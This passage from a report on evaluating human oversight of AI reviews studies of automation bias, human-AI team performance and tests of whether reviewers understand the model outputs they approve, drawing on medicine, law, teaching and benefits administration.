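Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A test that included only correct suggestions would have missed most of the difference between the groups. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

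These results do not show that automation bias caused the whole drop. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. Right suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column, and wrong ones may have lowered those in the second. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to rate. The rate of wrong suggestions, 12 in 50, is high for a working system.

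In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, with and without AI markings. False markings affected inexperienced readers most. When the AI marked something that was not an aneurysm, they called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. These results suggest that experience may protect against wrong advice, but nine readers are too few to establish that it does so in general.

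### Is AI advice especially misleading?

Teaching people about AI does not necessarily protect them either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added deliberate errors for three of the cases. Both groups could ignore the advice and use conventional resources. The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies that the graders did not know which group a doctor was in.

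Doctors given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so if the loss was confined to those cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, the trial confirms only that doctors do worse with bad information and does not show a bias towards machines. The trial cannot rule this out because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group without recommendations, so part of the 14 points may reflect the good advice that only one group received.

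Goulas and colleagues' experiment on marking comes close to the comparison the objection calls for. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI system. The researchers told the teachers which of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair mark, which was three points for a teacher who kept the suggested 5.

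| Suggested mark | Average distance, labelled "colleague" | Average distance, labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.20 points in the raw averages. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the increase was 0.30 points, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.50. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from this increase. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no difference beyond chance.

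The result supports most of the objection, since teachers' marks were far from fair even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. The objection is not entirely right, because the same mistake had a modestly larger effect under an AI label, though only when it was harsh. It's also unclear how much the suggested mark itself contributed, since no teachers marked the exercise without one. Kindness may have led some to give weak work more than 2 anyway.

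Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* states the finding more strongly, saying that the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction". The experiment measured the average distance from the fair mark, which can grow because fewer teachers correct the mark or because they correct it by less. The university also highlights that younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI marks. The paper presents this more cautiously because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

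The reason for the effect is also uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seems competent, but teachers rated the human's ability higher than the AI's in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been partly justifying those marks.

An organisation can measure how many AI errors its reviewers miss without knowing whether they would also miss a colleague's errors. But the answer matters when it chooses a remedy. If reviewers tend to accept any suggestion, whether from a person or an AI, a course about the weaknesses of AI will address only part of the problem.

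### Noticing that the whole system is unreliable

Reviewers who catch single errors may still not notice that a system has become unreliable. An evaluator can test whether they do by increasing the share of wrong outputs over time. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but set its suggestions to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording,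 as a further sign of malfunction.

The participants were right about 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also their catch rate for that block. That is much higher than the Anthropic testers' 13.6%, but the tasks have little in common. These participants had to classify every sound, half of the sounds were abnormal, and by the end all the suggestions they saw were wrong.

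Half of the participants gave their own classification before they saw the AI's. The researchers expected this to help by giving them something to compare the suggestion with. These participants' unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so they had not become too tired to do the task, and the later recordings were not noticeably harder. Yet they often gave up their own right answers after seeing the AI's. In the last block, they ended with the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. With 24 people in each group, this gap could well be chance (p ≈ 0.09), so the experiment does not show that judging first did harm, but it gives no sign that it helped either.

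Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Those who judged first became less confident in their own unaided classifications, even though these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Doctors in a clinic would have the patient in front of them and more information, but they would also have other work, and a real system would probably fail less abruptly.

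Reviewers might do better if they see the result of each decision. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians this feedback in two online experiments. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

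| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity": received the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "High sensitivity": average rating | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| "Low sensitivity": received the drug | 56% | 37% |
| "Low sensitivity": average rating | 51.0 | 47.2 |

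In the first experiment, the false labels led the physicians to withhold an effective drug from many patients who would have benefited. In the second, the drug did nothing, but the physicians still rated it as fairly effective, and rated it higher for patients with the "high sensitivity" label.

The physicians' own decisions made the evidence harder to interpret. In the first experiment, they treated so many of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients that an average of only about three went without the drug, which left too few for an easy comparison. This does not explain the second experiment's ratings for "low sensitivity" patients, since the physicians treated about 11 of them and left 19 untreated. Around 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0, yet the average rating was 47.2.

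The physicians may also have had sensible reasons to trust the labels. They knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them the system was experimental. Vinas and colleagues also point out that doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. No group in the experiments received labels from a human source, so the results cannot show that AI labels have more influence than human ones. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among ordinary internet users without explicitly saying that the labels came from AI, which suggests that false labels can mislead people whoever supplies them.

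## Comparing the human alone, the model alone and the two together

An organisation can have its staff work alone, use the model alone, or have staff work with the model and review its output. An evaluator compares all three to find out which works best. Researchers call them the three "arms" of the comparison.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why it matters to measure the human alone, the model alone and the two together. The experiment tested people from the same participant pool on different tasks, with the same kind of screen and equally accurate AI systems.

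| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on the hotel reviews and 9 on the birds. On the hotel reviews, people and the AI together were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, so without the AI-alone arm the larger gain would misleadingly look like the greater success. The people-alone arm was needed to show that people could already classify birds better than the AI.

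Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for a combination that beats people alone, and "human-AI synergy" for one that beats both people alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is the relevant test when the law requires a person to decide, because the alternative to AI assistance is then a person without it. If the model could work unsupervised, review has to improve on the model's own results. The doctors in the Barrett's study achieved augmentation but not synergy, since they made fewer errors with the AI than without it but more than the AI made alone.

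When some errors do much more harm than others, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest comparing the human alone, the model alone and the two together on a measure that weights each error by the harm it does.

In small studies, chance also makes synergy harder to show. Suppose people and the model are each right 80% of the time, and the evaluator tests each on a separate sample of 100 cases. One will usually score higher by chance, and the higher score will average about 82%. A combination that was also right 80% of the time would then seem worse than the better of the two alone. Larger samples reduce this problem, and the report should give the results of all three arms so that readers can compare the combination with both people and the model.

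### Setting up a fair comparison

The model-alone arm is usually the easiest to run. The evaluator gives the model the same cases and has the same graders assess its answers, without telling them where the answers came from. The other two arms need more planning because people differ in skill, remember cases and get tired.

An experiment that randomly assigns each reviewer to work either with or without the model needs many reviewers to even out differences in skill. In a crossover design, each reviewer works both ways, so the evaluator can compare the same person's performance with and without the model. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used several versions of this design with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. There were four conditions: the radiologists worked with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or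 without the patient's clinical history.

| Radiologists | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 15 different patients in each condition, in random order | Cannot show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes |
| 33 | Read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient |
| 35 | Read 50 patients without AI and then again with it | Cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look |

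The two-week gap seems to have worked, because radiologists' estimates moved towards an AI prediction on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session. However, a gap is less likely to make them forget a general lesson, such as a reminder to check the edges of the image. Randomising the order of the conditions at least prevents such lessons from always favouring the same condition.

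Time limits can favour one arm too. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, participants had up to ten minutes per case, whereas attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four. The researchers allowed more time because the participants were new to the work. A shorter limit might have increased the tool's accuracy advantage, since people without it would have had to leave documents unread. It might also have reduced the time the tool saved, because both groups could have used the full time.

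The people working alone and those working with the model should have the same records, instructions and screen, apart from the model's output. If only the assisted group receives a well-organised file, the model may get credit for an improvement that came from the file. The model should have the information it would have in real use, but the evaluator needs to consider how this affects the grading. In the radiology experiment, the AI used only the X-ray, while the five specialists who set the reference standard also had the clinical history, which made the standard harder for the AI to match.

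Evaluators should also choose the main outcome before they see any results, and preferably publish that choice. Otherwise, an evaluator who measures accuracy, speed, confidence and satisfaction can present whichever one improved as the purpose of the study. Agarwal and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, including the two broad findings they would judge the radiologists on: abnormalities of the heart and central chest, and cloudy areas in the lungs.

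### Average results across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A *g* of 0.5 means that the combination scored half a standard deviation higher than whatever it was compared with.

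| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

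On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. There was a statistically significant difference between decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The combination appeared to do better than either alone in creation tasks, but only 34 of the results came from such tasks, too few to confirm this.

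The relative strength of the human and the AI made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That may be right, but the break-even condition for review is harder to meet when the model is more accurate, and this alone could explain part of the pattern.

These averages are a weak guide to any particular workplace, because the participants ranged from doctors to people doing short paid tasks online and the results varied far more than chance would explain. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the findings apply to the usual form of review. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

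The experiments mostly predate generative AI, but a newer analysis found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results (about 9%) included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest could show whether AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI.

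AI agents did most of the work in this newer analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so the exact figures deserve some caution. When experiments with unusual results were left out, the shortfall of the human and model together against the better of the two alone shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. However, the researchers tested many factors of this kind without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these results as ideas for new experiments.

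Improving the model does not necessarily improve what the human and model produce together. Merali ran an experiment with more than 500 professionals and 13 language models of differing ability. Better models produced better raw output, but after people edited that output, its quality did not rise with the model's ability. An organisation that measured only the edited work might conclude that a new model was no better than the old one. It should therefore repeat the model-alone arm whenever it changes models.

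### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

The AI system that radiologists used in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment scored 0.85 on a common scale of diagnostic accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's own estimate with the AI's prediction scored 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

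Even so, seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Accuracy here means closeness to the specialists' reference standard, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. The predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. But clinical history did help, reducing the average distance from the reference standard by 4.0%.

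The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when they gave high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure without the AI, and harmed those who were confident without it that the condition was absent. On average, extra information should never worsen the decisions of someone who combines the evidence correctly, because they can ignore an uninformative prediction.

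To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if the patient does not. For the ideal reasoner, both *b* and *d* are 1. The radiologists' behaviour best fitted a model in which they made two errors. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (*b* was smaller than *d*), which the paper calls "automation neglect". They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the evidence twice.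 The paper calls this "signal dependence neglect".

An invented case shows how the errors interact. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The AI then gives a prediction that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Much of that prediction reflects the shadow she has already seen. Among patients whose X-rays look as suspicious to her as this one, the prediction is only 1.5 times as common in those with the disease, so 1.5 is the right strength to give this evidence. The table assumes that a radiologist who underweights the AI gives it half the correct weight (*b* = 0.5).

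| How she uses the prediction | Odds multiplied by | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1.5 | 60% |
| Gives it half the correct weight | 1.2 | 55% |
| Counts the shadow twice | 4 | 80% |
| Makes both errors | 2 | 67% |

A radiologist who only underweights the AI still adjusts her estimate in the right direction and never too far, so the prediction cannot make her decisions worse. But double counting can make her adjust too far. If she orders further tests whenever the chance of disease exceeds 65%, making both errors leads her to order tests that the evidence does not justify. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but make the double counting more harmful.

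The two errors are patterns in the radiologists' estimates, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. The AI system dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of its predictions, which is little practice compared with months of daily use. The researchers calculate that if radiologists could not learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI.

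### Comparing with past records in Colorado

Comparing a new system with an organisation's old records, to save the cost of a people-alone arm, can be misleading, as a trial in Colorado shows. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe their work with the state's labour department on an AI tool for unemployment claims. When a worker and a former employer give different accounts of why the job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends them further questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicators could edit.

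Eight adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. Each claim went to two adjudicators with the tool and two without it. Members of the department's quality team then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included a questionnaire the model had written alone or the one the department had originally sent.

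| Comparison | New version preferred | No preference | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone against the original (90 pairs) | 54% | 14% | 31% |
| Adjudicators without the tool against the original (105 pairs) | 56% | 18% | 26% |

The model did better than the department's old records, but adjudicators working without the tool did better than those records by at least as much. Comparing only the model with the old records would have made the tool look like a clear improvement. The quality team compared 750 pairs of questionnaires, each pair with one written using the tool and one written without it, and found no difference beyond chance. The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, also no more than chance could explain, and increased the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3. The paper describes the model as having "significantly outperformed" the historical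 baseline, but even that result had a *p*-value of 0.1, which falls short of the usual standard for significance.

Magesh and colleagues give several possible reasons why the old questionnaires were worse. The department chose the participants, who may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator. The participants also had no backlog and saw the information in one place, and they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial (the Hawthorne effect). These advantages applied equally to adjudicators with and without the tool, so comparing them is fair.

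The quality team strongly preferred questionnaires completed by adjudicators with the tool to those completed by the model alone. It also favoured adjudicators without the tool over the model. Adjudicators therefore improved the model's drafts, but did no better with the drafts than without them. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions.

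User satisfaction would also have led to the wrong conclusion. All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful, and half believed that it saved time. One result was encouraging. The quality team strongly preferred the questionnaires written with the tool by adjudicators who said it often helped them find new topics. However, this group had only two members, and the researchers formed it from a survey taken after the adjudicators had used the tool. The result does not show that the tool would help new recruits, though that would be worth testing. The trial also measured the quality of questions, which matters only if better questions lead to better or faster decisions on benefits.

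### Assisted reviewers who improved

The default-judgment study had a more favourable result. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to check debt-collection cases with or without an AI assistant. For each legal requirement, the assistant said whether the case met it and quoted the relevant passages from the court files. Students who had the assistant were about 26% faster and more accurate. Averaged over the seven requirements, the published figures are:

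| | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were right | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The students with the assistant clearly did better than those without it. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though this advantage may have been due to chance. At worst, they seem to have roughly matched an assistant that did better than students working alone, whereas in the earlier meta-analysis people usually made a stronger AI's results worse. The assistant's quotations may explain the difference, because students could check a date in the file much faster than they could find it. No group used the assistant without quotations, so the study cannot confirm this.

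Overall accuracy is a poor measure for this task because most cases met most requirements. There were only 89 defects in 1,428 checks, so a student who accepted everything without reading it would have been right 93.8% of the time, as often as the students with the assistant. The evaluator has to look at the catch rate and the false-correction rate as well. Here the reviewer's task is to find defects in court filings, so the relevant rates are the share of defects that students found and the number of times they objected to a requirement that the case had met. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

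| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 89) | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |
| Unjustified objections (of 1,339) | 144 (11%) | 76 (6%) |

Both numbers improved, which could not have happened if the students had accepted everything. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer unjustified objections. The increase in defects found is less certain because it amounts to eight cases, six of them under a single requirement. That requirement, which limits the creditor to the sums claimed in the original complaint, was also the only one on which the students with the assistant were less accurate overall than the assistant alone.

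Comparing assisted students with the court's record would have exaggerated the assistant's benefit, as in Colorado. The court had rejected none of the 92 sampled requests for default judgment, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Students without the assistant were far more likely to reject such cases, probably because they had a checklist and more time. The study therefore shows that the assistant helped inexperienced reviewers in good conditions. Experienced court staff might benefit less because they already know where to look, or more because they have so little time.

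### When some outcomes stay hidden

All these studies had a reference standard or a panel that could judge every case. A court deciding whether to release defendants has neither, but researchers can still learn something about the effect of an algorithm's risk score by showing it to a judge in a random half of cases.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, developed a framework that groups defendants by what would happen under each decision the judge could make. A "safe" defendant would return to court either way. In a "preventable" case, the defendant would return only after a strict decision. A "risky" defendant would fail to return either way, which is possible when the strict decision is cash bail, because a defendant who pays it goes free. A useful score should make judges stricter in preventable cases and more lenient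 in safe ones.

Nobody can tell which group every defendant belongs to, but random assignment makes each group about the same size with and without the score. In the earlier example, with 1,000 defendants in each half, the strict decision is jail, so there are no risky defendants. Judges without the score released 700 defendants, of whom 100 failed to appear. The score led judges to jail 15 more preventable cases and five more safe defendants.

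The experiment shows the direction of each effect, but gives only a range for its size as a share. There are at least 100 preventable cases, the defendants who failed to appear without the score, and up to 400 if all 300 defendants whom judges jailed would also have failed to appear. The 15 additional preventable cases that judges jail with the score are therefore between 3.75% and 15% of the total. The five additional safe defendants are roughly 0.6% to 0.8% of a total between 600 and 900.

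To narrow the range to a single figure, the evaluator must assume that the records contain everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That is a strong assumption, because a judge can also see how a defendant behaves in court.

As Magesh and colleagues note, Imai and colleagues' experiment involved only one judge. Another judge might respond differently to the score. A judge who sees scores in half the cases may also learn which facts produce a high score and apply that knowledge to the other half, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is.

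The model-alone arm is still difficult to evaluate because a court cannot normally let an algorithm decide whom to jail just to see what happens. The evaluator instead has to calculate what the algorithm would have decided. As with the rejected loan applications, the range between the best and worst cases may be too wide to show whether the judge or the algorithm makes fewer mistakes.

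## Checking whether reviewers understand what they approve

A reviewer who approves everything a good model produces will be right nearly as often as one who understands each output. The difference shows when the model makes a mistake, and by then it may be too late. Evaluators can find out earlier whether reviewers understand the outputs by testing what they can do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) take this approach to statistical models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They argue that a model's interpretability should be "defined by user behavior", because its designer's intuition may be wrong.

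### Four tests of understanding

An evaluator can ask reviewers to predict the model's output on a new case, say what change to the input would alter that output, find the faulty step in a wrong output, and say what would happen if they approved an action. These tasks usually get harder in that order.

In the first case, a lender's model recommends declining a loan if the applicant's monthly repayments would exceed 35% of take-home pay, or if the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. It recommends approving all other loans. Real models are rarely this simple. The reviewers know this one only from working with it.

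In the other case, a company asks an AI agent to delete customers who have bought nothing for three years, but to keep anyone with an unpaid invoice. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Back up the customer database.
2. Make list A, of customers who have bought nothing for three years.
3. Make list B, by taking customers with unpaid invoices off list A.
4. Delete everyone on list A.
5. Tell the manager how many customers it deleted.

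| Test | Question | Right answer | Chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | An applicant takes home €3,000 a month, would repay €900 and missed a payment four months ago. Will the model recommend approval? | No | 50% |
| Say what would alter it | The model recommends declining an applicant who takes home €3,000, would repay €1,200 and has never missed a payment. What would reverse this: (a) €200 more pay, (b) €250 less in repayments, (c) five more years in the same job or (d) €20,000 in savings? | (b) | 25% |
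| Find the faulty step | Which of the plan's five steps is wrong, if any? | Step 4, which should use list B | 17% |
| State the consequences | Will the plan (a) delete customers who owe money, (b) delete customers who bought something last year, (c) leave a copy of the deleted records, (d) notify the customers? | Yes, no, yes, no | 6% for all four |

The evaluator scores the reviewer's prediction against what the model recommends, even if the reviewer thinks the recommendation is wrong. If the model approves 80% of applicants, someone who always predicts approval will score 80%, so the test should contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals. When the output is a number, the score can be the gap between the reviewer's guess and the model's figure, which is the measure Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used.

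The evaluator finds the right answer to the question about changes by running the altered applications through the model, rather than relying on the model's own account of its reasons, which may be wrong. The question is harder than a simple prediction because the reviewer has to know which facts count and how much each one matters.

Reviewers who find the faulty step in a plan should get a second point for explaining what is wrong with it. A reviewer who rejects a plan only because deleting customer records sounds risky has caught the error, but may approve the next faulty plan if it sounds harmless. Some plans should have no faulty step, so that "none" is sometimes the right answer.

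For the last test, the evaluator can run the plan on a copy of the database and see what happens. The consequences may depend on things outside the plan, so a reviewer can follow all five steps and still not know that the billing software needs the deleted records.

A single question gives little evidence of whether a reviewer understands the model. Someone who guesses on 20 questions with four options each will get five right on average, and nine or more about 4% of the time, so a score below nine is weak evidence of understanding. Some questions are also easy to answer from common sense. Giving the same questions to people who have never worked with the model shows how much of a reviewer's score comes from knowing the model.

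### What people report and what they do

Asking reviewers whether they trust or understand a model takes much less effort than testing them. Their answers are somewhat informative but can be falsely reassuring. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to judge 21 short fictional cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it.

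On average, these ratings were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjustment for other differences. Participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right and lost points for each bad decision. A lower rating can still be high enough for someone to accept the advice, so a questionnaire alone would have given a misleading impression of healthy scepticism.

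Participants also rejected 112 of the 680 correct recommendations, or 16.5%. Together, the two rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.0, which means participants had some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. They made the wrong decision in 34% of cases. With the same ability and the best possible threshold for objecting, they would still have been wrong in about 31%, so urging them to be more suspicious would have achieved little.

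These figures include 50 cases in which participants did not answer within 45 seconds, which the researchers counted as rejections. Without these cases, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.1% of the right ones. A bigger limitation is that nobody judged the cases without AI. As Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not show that people recognised an error and accepted it anyway. Many may never have noticed the error. The participants came from a paid online panel and reported their own professions, and most nurses do not diagnose patients as part of their job.

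### Seeing how a model works

Showing reviewers how a model works is an obvious way to help them understand it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with apartment prices in New York. In their first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated what apartments had sold for, most of them with help from a model. Some saw a model that used two facts, the floor area and the number of bathrooms, while others saw one that used eight. Only some could see the formula. All the versions gave the same prices for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

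People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's price, the easiest of the four tests. But they followed its prices no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model with its formula hidden, although following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, so their ratings again differed from their behaviour.

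Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, produced the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people who had the model.

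Someone can therefore pass a prediction test and still miss the model's mistakes, so an evaluator who cares about mistakes has to test directly whether reviewers notice them. The participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to estimate prices, and a surveyor might well have noticed the bathrooms.

### Explanations in words

Language models can now write a fluent reason for almost any output. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared such reasons with other ways of presenting a diagnosis. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI system was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map of the important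 parts of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V. The table shows how much the AI's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

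Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. As in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations may have affected people's willingness to accept advice more than their ability to judge it. GPT-4V wrote its explanations to fit a different model's predictions. When that model mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Participants were also more willing to follow correct advice when it came with a poor written explanation than when it came with a poor heat map or poorly chosen similar images.

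Written explanations still gave the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, though the overall differences between formats could be due to chance. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written explanations would do better than the bare prediction only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. An organisation that measured only average accuracy with a good model would see a benefit and miss the greater harm when the AI is wrong, which is when review matters most.

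The other experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever the format. These figures don't establish that the doctors caught the AI's errors, although Zewe describes the result that way in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The doctors had few right answers to lose, and swapping one wrong diagnosis for another doesn't lower accuracy. Counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

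Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, it raised accuracy by 8.1 points more than written explanations did, but the 95% interval runs from 4.4 points in favour of written explanations to 20.7 points against them. Written explanations did make doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help an organisation decide which cases need a second opinion.

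### When checking is cheaper than the task itself

A more promising view is that explanations help when they make checking an output easier than doing the task. Suppose a model recommends declining a loan because the applicant has "a weak financial profile". To verify this, a loan officer must read the whole file, which is the work the model was meant to save. She could check the explanation in half a minute if it said instead that the income on the form is €600 higher than on the payslip on page 4.

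The time it takes to check an output matters most when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose that 2% of outputs are wrong and each missed error does as much harm as losing 30 minutes of work. Checking an output then saves at most 36 seconds on average (2% of 30 minutes). A longer check isn't worth making unless errors can do much more harm than this, and a reviewer who senses that it isn't worthwhile will start to skip it.

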